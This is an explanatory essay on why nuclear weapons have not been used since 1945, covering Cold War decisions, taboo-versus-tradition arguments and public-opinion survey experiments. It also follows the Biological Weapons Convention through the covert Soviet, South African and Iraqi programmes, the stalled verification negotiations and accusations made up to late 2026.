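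When Chinese troops drove the UN forces south in Korea in the winter of 1950, the United States had a few hundred atomic bombs, the Soviet Union had a handful, and China and North Korea had none. In the political scientist T. V. Paul's view, President Truman was reluctant to use the bomb because he feared how other states would react, above all America's allies. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) cites Paul along with a classified State Department memo predicting a "disastrous loss of confidence on the part of Western Europe". Truman had personal reasons too. The day after Nagasaki he had stopped further atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

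President Eisenhower was more willing to use the bomb. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 show him and Dulles agreeing that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. In May the council approved plans to attack China with atomic weapons if the United States had to widen the war. Eisenhower never had to decide, because the armistice came in July. Leaders evidently already felt a prohibition strong enough to be an obstacle, but they were willing to discuss getting rid of it.

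American officials discussed an atomic strike again in 1954, when Communist forces besieged the French at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Douglas MacArthur, a State Department official and nephew of the general, warned that a strike would raise a "great hue and cry throughout the parliaments of the free world".

During the Vietnam War, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons. North Vietnam had none, but its two patrons, the Soviet Union and China, did. China had tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1966 JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon, studied whether small nuclear weapons would help the American war effort. They concluded that even if the Communist side did not respond in kind, the effect on world opinion and on allies would be "extremely unfavorable", and that Japan might abandon its treaty obligations. They also expected little military gain. If the Soviet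 Union or China supplied the other side with nuclear weapons, they warned, crowded American bases would make much better targets than scattered guerrillas.

General William Westmoreland nonetheless began secret preparations to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam during the siege of Khe Sanh in early 1968, until President Johnson stopped them. Richard Nixon wrote in 1985 that using the bomb in Vietnam would have caused a "domestic and international uproar" and damaged American foreign policy on all fronts. But on a White House tape from April 1972, he suggested using the bomb to his adviser Henry Kissinger, who replied that it would be too much.

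Iraq in 1991 is the closest case to a clean test. It had no nuclear weapons and no patron willing to fight for it, and much of its army was in open desert. American commanders also feared that Iraq would use gas. Secretary of State James Baker wrote in his memoirs that he deliberately let Iraq's foreign minister think the United States might answer a gas attack with nuclear weapons, although President George H. W. Bush had already ruled that out.

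General Colin Powell recalled in *My American Journey* (1995) that when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked him about nuclear options. Powell answered that nobody was going to let that genie loose. Cheney agreed, but wanted him to look into it anyway. The study showed that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single armoured division in the desert. Powell showed it to Cheney and then had it destroyed.

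| War | Who could have replied with nuclear weapons? | Reasons against use that officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | The Soviet Union, with very few bombs | Reaction of allies; Truman's revulsion |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | The Soviet Union and China, on North Vietnam's behalf | World opinion; loss of allies; little military gain; exposed American bases |
| Gulf, 1991 | Practically nobody | A line that neither Powell nor Cheney meant to cross; too many weapons needed |

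Fear of retaliation by the target itself explains none of these decisions. Fear of the target's patron may have mattered in Korea and Vietnam, but hardly in the Gulf. In the two earlier wars, officials repeatedly raised what other countries would think. This concern was self-interested, but it rested partly on a moral judgment, because allies would have been less appalled if they had seen the bomb as just another weapon. Officials' memos may also understate their moral objections, since someone who thought nuclear use was wrong might still have argued from its practical consequences, which were more likely to persuade a general.

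### Taboo, tradition, or deterrence and luck

Tannenwald argues that these scattered inhibitions developed into a taboo, which she defines as a de facto prohibition on first use. In her account, the taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong, not the fact that nobody has used them since 1945.

Hardly anyone held that belief in 1945. Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings, and the air force planned to drop atomic bombs on cities much as it had dropped conventional ones. But in June 1945 a group of scientists on the bomb project suggested that public disapproval might make the bomb as unusable as poison gas had become. American officials took the comparison seriously enough to play down the deaths from radiation in Japan, which looked like poisoning.

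Tannenwald attributes the change partly to protest movements and partly to Soviet diplomacy, which encouraged those movements in order to discredit a weapon in which the United States was ahead. Some 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition against the bomb in 1950. Leaders also set precedents. Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs and insisted that they were not ordinary military weapons. Each year without use made any later use look more like a break with custom.

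The United States resisted much of this, because a ban on first use would have taken away a weapon it relied on for security. That resistance is Tannenwald's best evidence that powerful states did not simply write a rule to suit themselves. She adds that the superpowers reached a strategic stalemate only in the 1960s, after the taboo had begun to form.

The taboo she describes restricts only use. It does not stop states from owning nuclear weapons or openly preparing to use them, and Truman himself began an immense build-up. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had as many as 70,000 nuclear weapons between them (Schwartz 2024, *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*). The taboo covers only first use, like the Geneva Protocol as states with no-first-use reservations understood it. The law is less clear than the taboo. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found nuclear use generally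 unlawful, but could not say whether that held when a state's survival was at stake.

T. V. Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) uses the weaker term "tradition" instead of "taboo". A taboo in the strict sense rules out even considering an act, and Eisenhower, Westmoreland and Nixon all considered using nuclear weapons. Paul argues that leaders treat nuclear weapons as different out of habit, and expect that breaking the habit would hurt their reputation and set a dangerous precedent. He also looks beyond the United States, to wars such as Israel's with Egypt and Syria in 1973 and Britain's with Argentina in 1982. In both, states without nuclear weapons attacked one that had them, which suggests that they did not expect a nuclear reply.

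Sceptics think that deterrence and luck are enough to explain the record. Nuclear-armed rivals fear each other's retaliation. Against weaker enemies, nuclear weapons would rarely have achieved much that conventional bombs could not, and a leader might still worry about encouraging others to use them. An example of luck comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine. One of its crew later said that the captain had wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. A belief that nuclear use is wrong would do little to restrain exhausted officers who think the war has already started.

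The Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars count against the narrowest form of the deterrence argument, but they don't show whether taboo, tradition or lack of usefulness mattered most. A decisive case would need an enemy who could not retaliate, a target that only a nuclear weapon could destroy, and leaders who still refused to use one. None of the three wars meets all these conditions, so survey researchers have tried to construct such cases as hypothetical scenarios.

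### Survey experiments on nuclear use

In older polls, American approval of Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb fell from about 85 per cent in 1945 to 45 per cent in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The decline seemed to show a growing aversion to the bomb, but respondents could disapprove of a strike seventy years in the past without giving anything up.

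*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans would still reject nuclear weapons if that meant giving up a military advantage. Respondents considered invented scenarios involving al-Qaeda. In one, described in Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), the group had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The researchers varied how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work against the target. Willingness to use nuclear weapons rose steeply when they were more effective, and most respondents would then approve of a nuclear strike. Those who objected mainly feared setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which fits Paul's tradition of non-use better than a taboo. Press says in Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*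 that the team had expected strong aversion and designed the experiment to find out how large an incentive would overcome it.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then recreated Truman's choice with a modern enemy. In July 2015 they presented a representative sample of Americans with a hypothetical war that Iran had started. The war had already killed more than 10,000 American service members (as summarised in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*), and an invasion would probably kill 20,000 more. The president could instead bomb an Iranian city to end the war. When a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 55.6 per cent of respondents preferred it to the invasion. When it would kill 2 million, 47.7 per cent still did, so a twentyfold rise in deaths reduced support by only about eight percentage points. About 60 per cent said they would approve of either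 strike if the president ordered it. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

Schwartz tested whether people would be stricter with foreign countries than with their own. In 2021 he ran three experiments in the United States and one in India, varying which country carried out the strike. In three of the four experiments, the target was a terrorist group's underground nuclear weapons laboratory, and the strike would unintentionally kill 1,000 civilians. The other returned to the war with Iran, where the strike would deliberately kill 100,000.

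| Scenario | Respondents | Approval of a nuclear strike by their own country | By an ally or partner | By a rival or distrusted state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist laboratory | About 800 Americans | 53.8% | 54.3% (France) | About 40% (Russia), 44% (Pakistan) |
| War with Iran | About 900 Americans | 53.7% | 48.9% (Israel) | Not tested |
| Terrorist laboratory | Over 650 Indians | 55.7% | 54.5% (United States) | About 37% (Pakistan) |
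| Terrorist laboratory | Over 900 Americans | 62.9% | Not tested | About 47% (Russia) |

Support for strikes by foreign countries ranged from 37 to 54 per cent, and people judged allies and partners about as leniently as their own government. Schwartz had preregistered the prediction that they would judge allies more harshly. In the last experiment, which also varied the weapon, 72.8 per cent approved of an American conventional strike, about ten points more than approved of an American nuclear strike.

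His respondents were less willing to favour a nuclear strike when they had other options. 40.1 per cent preferred an American nuclear strike on Iran to continuing the ground war, and about a third preferred it to bringing the troops home without a victory. Evidently, some people who would not choose a nuclear strike themselves would support a president who ordered one.

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) found more resistance. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults about a hypothetical war in which Japan, an American ally, was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. Each respondent compared ten pairs of possible American strikes on an enemy weapons factory. The researchers randomly assigned each strike a weapon, a 65 or 95 per cent chance of success, and a death toll of "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people, so they could estimate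 each feature's effect separately.

Respondents found cyber attacks the most acceptable, followed by conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear strikes. They picked the nuclear option in 32.7 per cent of the choices that included one, compared with about half if they had been indifferent to the weapon. Even when the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear one. On a five-point approval scale, replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered the average score by 0.91, while raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered it by 0.57. By this measure, the choice of a nuclear weapon mattered more than casualties, which Allison and colleagues call the main influence on support.

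They also asked whether China would respond with a significant counterattack. Nearly nine in ten respondents expected one after either a conventional or a chemical strike, so the likelihood of retaliation doesn't explain the ranking. The severity of retaliation might explain some of it, since a nuclear reply would be worse than any other, but the survey did not measure how severe respondents expected it to be.

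*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), published in the *Texas National Security Review*, reused the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults and varied the number of American soldiers at risk. When the scenario did not mention military deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians to continuing the ground war. When the ground war would kill 40,000 soldiers, half preferred the strike. Support for a strike killing 2 million also rose, from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent.

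The researchers then offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for nuclear use rose from 27.6 to 40.0 per cent. The smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 people, now looked like the moderate option, and one respondent called it "kind of like a bargain". An adviser could have the same effect on a president, even unintentionally, by listing a worse strike beside the one under discussion.

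These results differ partly because the questions differ. Support is highest when researchers ask people to approve of a strike on an enemy without nuclear weapons, and lower when people must choose it over several alternatives or when the enemy is China or Russia. Information also affects people's answers. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment in 2020 with questions about the laws of war, and found that legal and ethical norms restrained respondents. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works, reports that he and Valentino have found that attitudes shift with the arguments people encounter in press reports.

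These figures are inconsistent with a taboo that rules out nuclear use in all circumstances, but they are compatible with a weaker norm, which Schwartz accepts exists. He points out that a large share of respondents still rejected a nuclear strike even though his scenarios emphasized its benefits.

### What the surveys leave open

Critics object that most of these experiments classify every reason for restraint as either self-interest or morality, even though reasons of the same type can support opposite choices. Small, accurate nuclear weapons illustrate this problem. The American B61-12 bomb can be set to a yield as low as 0.3 kilotons, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima explosion, and its guidance may bring it within five metres of a target. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with standard missiles, but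 perhaps as few as 700 with precise low-yield weapons.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Likely effect of small, accurate ones |
|---|---|
| The enemy's reply would do unbearable damage | Weaker restraint, since a limited strike might bring only a limited reply |
| The enemy would really carry out its threat | Stronger restraint, since a threat to use a small weapon is easier to believe |
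| Any nuclear use is wrong | No change |
| Killing civilians is wrong | Weaker restraint, since fewer civilians would die |

Researchers cannot predict which of these effects would win from a survey that shows only that "self-interest" outweighs "morality". The critics also doubt that norms work as fixed rules that people either accept or reject. Politicians argue over what a norm requires, and supporters of nuclear use can now argue that strikes with precise weapons comply with the laws of war.

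A more basic objection is that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Tannenwald has replied to the surveys that the taboo is increasingly an elite phenomenon. Schwartz's answer relies partly on Joshua Kertzer's comparison of 162 pairs of experiments, in which ordinary people and elites reacted in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. That supports using the public to learn what raises or lowers support for nuclear use. It doesn't show that the two groups start from the same level of support, which is what matters for whether a taboo exists. In declassified American war games, for instance, players avoided nuclear weapons and cited "world revulsion" at their use.

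If Truman and Dulles held back because they expected allies to desert them, and allied publics are in fact more tolerant, as Schwartz's findings suggest, then part of the restraint rested on a mistake that later leaders could correct. His surveys do not quite establish this, because an American judging a French attack on terrorists does not run the risk that Europeans did in the 1950s, when they lived within reach of Soviet bombs and had good reason to fear an American nuclear strike.

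These experiments all measure attitudes to using nuclear weapons. None tests whether people object as strongly to building or keeping them, so the experiments cannot show that a use restriction has firmer public support than a possession ban. Allison and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of their respondents strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but that figure does not distinguish a ban on use from a ban on possession.

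Their ranking suggests that a strong aversion to use can exist without a possession ban. Respondents disliked nuclear weapons, which the United States may legally own, more than chemical and biological weapons, which it may not. But the order is uncertain, because Michal Smetana and colleagues found in 2023 that Americans preferred nuclear strikes to chemical ones, perhaps because they associate gas with rogue states.

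### Threats and doctrine since 2022

Russia has put the norm against nuclear use under heavy strain since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. President Putin announced a higher alert for his nuclear forces within days, and has since used nuclear threats to discourage Western governments from helping Ukraine. In November 2024 he approved a looser doctrine. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state. The new version allows a nuclear response if the attack poses a "critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, and treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both.

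Other nuclear powers have also given the weapons a larger role. The United States decided in 2018 to put low-yield warheads on submarine missiles, and it plans to add a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. China is expanding its arsenal quickly, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has ended.

Only a nuclear attack would breach the norm against use, and Russia has not made one, despite setbacks that gave it some motive. In September 2022 it claimed to annex four Ukrainian provinces. Within weeks Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, retook Kherson, the capital of one of them. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region and held some of it for months.

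As in Korea, it is hard to say what held Russia back. Ukraine could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States had privately and publicly warned of catastrophic consequences, and China, whose support Russia needed, had spoken out against nuclear use. A nuclear strike also might not have regained much ground. Public opinion may have mattered less to Putin than any of these, but Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians were more likely to disapprove of a nuclear strike than a conventional one in an imagined war with NATO, and that they did not support even a demonstration explosion in an empty area.

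Russia's nuclear threats did break with a narrower form of restraint. In 2005 Tannenwald listed direct nuclear threats to deter conventional attack among the options that had become practically unthinkable for American leaders. Moscow now makes such threats openly. A state can make them for years without using a nuclear weapon, as both superpowers did in the 1950s. The threats may still do damage if they accustom officials and voters to treating nuclear use as one option among several.

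Some observers think this is already happening. In a short commentary, *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo*, Hoekema (2026), a council member of the scientists' disarmament movement Pugwash, describes a growing feeling that nuclear weapons are "normal" weapons that states may or may not use. Hoekema offers no data for this. Allison and colleagues are more hopeful and expect a strong public backlash against nuclear use when other options exist.

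The surveys published in 2026 cannot show whether the norm is weakening, because researchers collected the answers in 2023 and 2024, after the Russian threats began, and had not asked a comparable sample the same questions before. The only hint of a trend predates the invasion. Schwartz's respondents in 2021 were much less likely to prefer a nuclear strike on Iran than to approve of one, whereas Sagan and Valentino had found no significant gap in 2015. Schwartz suggests that the norm may have grown slightly stronger between the two surveys.

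In June 2025 the United States attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain at Fordow, a target much like those in the survey scenarios. It used conventional bombs weighing more than 13 tonnes each. Because these bombs were built for such targets, American leaders could respect the norm against nuclear use without giving up much.

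## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret programmes that broke it

Since 1945 the nuclear powers have kept their weapons without using them in war. The Soviet Union did much the same with biological weapons, building a huge programme but, as far as anyone has shown, never using them in war. However, it had promised in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention not to possess biological weapons, and it had made no such promise about nuclear weapons.

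### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

By 1969 the United States had worked on germ weapons for more than 25 years, and the work had not obviously failed. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker recounts in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) that trials at sea in the 1960s suggested a biological attack could affect people over a very large area.

The United States came under pressure to reconsider its biological weapons mainly because of controversy over chemical agents. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and critics at home and abroad condemned the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Members of Congress began asking about chemical and biological weapons together, and in May 1969 President Nixon ordered a review of both.

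Officials found the military case for germ weapons weak. Disease takes days to appear, the weather can ruin an attack, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, remembered the president saying that if anybody used germs on Americans, "we'll nuke 'em".

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who lobbied Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, also argued that a superpower had little need of germ weapons, but that poorer states might find them a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons and would learn how to make them from American research. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capability, but Nixon overruled them. He announced the decision on 25 November 1969, extended it to toxins three months later, and had the stockpile destroyed by 1973.

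The Americans gave up germ weapons because they thought them of little use to a country with nuclear weapons and possibly of great use to others. That was a good reason to want a worldwide ban, but it gave no comparable reason to a government that still wanted the weapons.

### Accepting a ban that nobody could check

Britain's draft treaty of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union dropped that provision from the text they agreed in 1971. A party that suspected cheating could consult the other parties or complain to the Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto.

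The Soviet government had long refused foreign inspections on its territory. American officials doubted that inspections would help anyway, since a small laboratory is easy to hide and most of its equipment has a lawful use. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons, so it had to give up almost nothing more to get a Soviet promise. An unverified ban seemed to them better than none, because American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack if the promise proved false.

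The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union became the convention's depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and the record of who has joined. Depositaries do not police compliance, and the Soviet Union was itself in breach from the day the convention took effect.

### The Soviet programme, 1972–1992

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. According to the fullest history, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Soviet leaders decided to modernise this work in the early 1970s, just as their diplomats were finishing the treaty. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, persuaded them that Soviet biology had fallen behind and that the new methods of genetic engineering had military uses.

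In 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and did make some real medicines. It worked for the Ministry of Defence, which also had its own biological institutes. Other research went on under the ministries of agriculture and health and the Academy of Sciences. Some factories were reserve plants that made ordinary products in peacetime and could switch to weapons in a war.

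One dataset puts the Soviet programme's peak workforce at 65,000. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he emigrated, gave a figure of about 60,000, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. Many of them did support work or knew only a cover story, so neither figure is a count of weapons scientists.

Soviet officials had several motives for breaking the treaty. Many assumed that the Americans were cheating too and that Nixon's announcement was a trick. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the FBI encouraged this belief by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. Alibek wrote that he believed in such a programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. If he was typical, the lack of inspections both hid Soviet cheating and encouraged it, because Soviet officials could not check American compliance.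 But Ovchinnikov and his colleagues also stood to gain money and laboratories whatever the Americans were doing.

#### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 an accidental release from a military biological facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, caused an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB took away hospital records.

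The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, while the convention's first review conference was meeting in Geneva. The Soviet government repeated the story about meat, and in 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present the evidence for it. Some Western scientists, including Meselson, found the story plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region, so an outbreak alone proved little.

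Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes that pointed to infection through the lungs rather than from food. Meselson had lent the official account more credibility than any other scientist in the West. After the Soviet collapse, he led a team to the city that interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Meselson and colleagues, did much to disprove the official account. It reported that most victims had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military compound on 2 April, and that animals had died in villages further along the same line.

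Even a correct explanation in 1979 would not have settled the legal question, because a leak of anthrax does not prove a breach under the convention's purpose test. Outsiders would also have needed to know how much anthrax was held and what it was intended for.

#### Defectors and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed that the organisation was developing biological weapons. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 rather than accuse him in public, because they wanted his reforms and several arms treaties to succeed. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) uses papers kept by a Central Committee official to show that senior Soviet officials were meanwhile discussing how to prepare the sites for foreign visitors.

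British and American experts visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites and often refused to answer questions, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive. Alibek, who had been near the top of the programme, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and gave his own account of it.

Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged early in 1992 that the programme had continued after the convention took effect. In April he banned any work that violated the convention, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to exchange visits. Foreign experts saw some civilian sites over the next two years, but Russia never opened its main military biological institutes, and the arrangement lapsed.

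### What the treaty changed

The convention did not stop the Soviet programme and may have made it more attractive. Because the other large powers had given up biological weapons, the Soviet Union could expect to be the only large power with a modern arsenal.

The treaty did force the Soviet Union to keep its programme secret. Soviet leaders could not threaten anyone with weapons they denied having, so the arsenal was useless for deterrence, the main use states have found for nuclear weapons. Hiding it required a false civilian industry and, after Sverdlovsk, more than a decade of lying to doctors and diplomats. Soviet leaders evidently thought the programme's benefits outweighed these burdens.

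The Biological Weapons Convention gave other governments a standard to appeal to. Under the Geneva Protocol alone, Britain and the United States would have had no legal complaint about Biopreparat. With the Convention in force, they could tell Gorbachev in 1990 that he was violating a treaty for which his own government was a depositary. It is hard to separate the effect of this from that of the Soviet Union's general weakness at the time. Yeltsin needed Western help and had good reason to blame the old regime.

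The other effect was on the states that had complied. The United States publicly suspected a violation from 1980 and was sure of it by 1990, yet it neither left the convention nor resumed making germ weapons. By contrast, the countries attacked with gas in the First World War used gas themselves within months. The United States gave up little by holding back, because it had nuclear weapons, so its restraint may have had more to do with the limited value of germ weapons than with the treaty. That restraint still meant that the largest known breach of the convention did not start an arms race.

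### South Africa and Iraq

Two smaller programmes came to light in the 1990s. Only one of the governments was a party to the convention while running its programme.

| State | Status under the convention | What exposed the programme | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Party and depositary from 1975 | Defectors | Western pressure and the Soviet collapse; Russia never fully opened its military sites |
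| South Africa | Party from 1975 | Foreign intelligence, then a public inquiry | The end of apartheid, with British and American pressure |
| Iraq | Signatory from 1972, party only from 1991 | UN inspectors and a defector | Defeat in war and forced disarmament |

South Africa's programme, Project Coast, began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor, and worked through front companies. Its defenders said it was a response to the danger of chemical attack in Angola. The biological side was small, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission heard in 1998 that much of it was meant to find ways to kill individual opponents of apartheid. This work plainly violated the convention, but a South African court acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002.

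Iraq's legal position was less clear because it had signed the convention but not ratified it, so Article I did not yet bind it. Under international law, a signatory is expected not to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying it, and filling bombs with germs and toxins surely did that. But the only rule on biological weapons that fully bound Iraq was the Geneva Protocol, which let it keep them. By January 1991 Iraq had filled about 180 bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but it used none of them in the Gulf War. The Security Council's ceasefire terms then required Iraq to disarm and called on it to ratify the convention.

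The UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any arms treaty provides, yet Iraq denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. It began to admit production that July, after inspectors confronted it with records of its purchases, and disclosed much more in August, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Governments then made the opposite mistake and suspected programmes that did not exist. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of suspected weapons programmes. According to Poor Toulabi, an American government report later concluded that Iraq had ended them about a decade earlier. Libya agreed to disarm in 2003, and Western experts who then went there found that its long-suspected biological programme had never existed.

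The convention's procedures did not uncover any of the three real programmes. They require one state to accuse another, and a state can do that with confidence only if it already has the evidence.

### The failed attempts to add verification

The parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In most years since, fewer than half have submitted a report. A false report carries no automatic penalty, and the Soviet Union took part in the exchange while Biopreparat was at its height.

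After the Gulf War, a group of government experts studied 21 ways to check compliance and concluded in 1993 that some of them, used together, could help. Formal negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants, allowed routine visits to some of them, and created an organisation that could investigate suspected breaches.

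The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that it would not catch cheats and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, cites the American concern for proprietary information as an example of the trade-off between openness and privacy. American drug and biotechnology companies had the most to lose from foreign visitors, and American biodefence laboratories did work that was hard to tell apart from weapons research. That September, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. Officials called the project defensive and lawful, but some lawyers disagreed because Article I makes no clear exception for copies.

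The negotiators worked by consensus, so American opposition ended the talks. Richard Guthrie, who has covered the convention's meetings since 2006, points out in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that the other countries could have carried on under a different rule, as several delegates wanted to do at the time.

Experience partly supports the American objection. If inspectors with almost unlimited rights needed four years to learn the truth about Iraq's programme, a few arranged visits were unlikely to prove anything against a determined government. But proof may be too high a standard. The experts who toured four Soviet institutes in 1991 saw only what their hosts allowed and still left with well-founded suspicions. A state planning a programme the size of Biopreparat would have had to expect such visits every few years.

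### Where the working group stands in late 2026

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when their review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate covers seven topics, including compliance, scientific developments and help for countries under biological attack. The group, too, works by consensus.

Progress was slow until the ninth session, in August 2026. At the end of the seventh, in December 2025, delegates had agreed on only about half of the chairman's draft report. The eighth, in February 2026, produced only a procedural report after a final day of "modest progress", in the words of CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). By the end of the ninth, officials calculated that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, including almost all of the part on what future verification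 talks should cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

That percentage makes the parties look closer to verification than they are. The draft would send the question to a further working group, and delegates have argued over whether anything that group discusses could be legally binding. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally binding" in August. The paragraphs already agreed are provisional, and no government has to stand by them if the whole report fails. Even complete success would create only a body to advise on science and another to organise technical cooperation, with no inspectors.

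Several old disputes remain. Importing countries want the right to challenge refusals to sell them biological materials and equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what to sell. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this issue as deeply contested. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. Russia has also disputed the rules for observers at the parties' annual meetings, so those meetings have done little since 2022 beyond scheduling further ones.

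The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might do better, and he thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. The Protocol's scope includes investigating alleged attacks, and it contains no promises about trade to argue over. If talks moved there, diplomats who cannot agree on how to check possession would fall back on the older rule, which requires them to check only use.

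The working group's last scheduled session is running from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, Tenth Session*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it with a video appeal for consensus, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Any recommendations would go to a review conference in 2027.

### Current accusations and the replies to them

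The United States makes the broadest accusations. According to the Washington Times (2025), the US State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) expresses concern that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran might not comply with the convention, and alleges that China's military has continued research on germs and toxins with possible military applications. Since 2021 the department has made the stronger assessment that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. All four governments deny violating the convention. The published reports include little of the intelligence behind their conclusions, so outsiders cannot judge those conclusions well, and the mistake over Iraq is a reason for caution.

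In February 2026, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands made a more specific accusation, that Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin found in certain frogs. Navalny had died in an Arctic prison in 2024. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands* (2026) argued that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity, and that the killing violated both the chemical and the biological conventions.

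Russia dismissed the claims as "absurd insinuations" in a note to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. It also argued that epibatidine falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW could not consider the matter. This argument looks weak, because the convention covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not. If it succeeded, the accusation would fall only under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no organisation to receive it.

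Russia has in turn alleged that the United States ran military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories did public health work. In 2022 Russia became the first state to complain to the Security Council under the convention. It asked for an investigation, but only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

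The dispute resumed in 2026, when the US director of national intelligence released material on long-standing American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. The summary in RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* mentions research on pathogens, some dangerous. The funding alone does not establish a violation of the convention.

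In October 2026 Russia and 17 other states, including China and Iran, asked for a review of the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged attacks. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report from Russian state media, notes that the mechanism's core procedures have not changed since 1990. They may well need updating, but investigators might have to visit several of the states asking for new rules.

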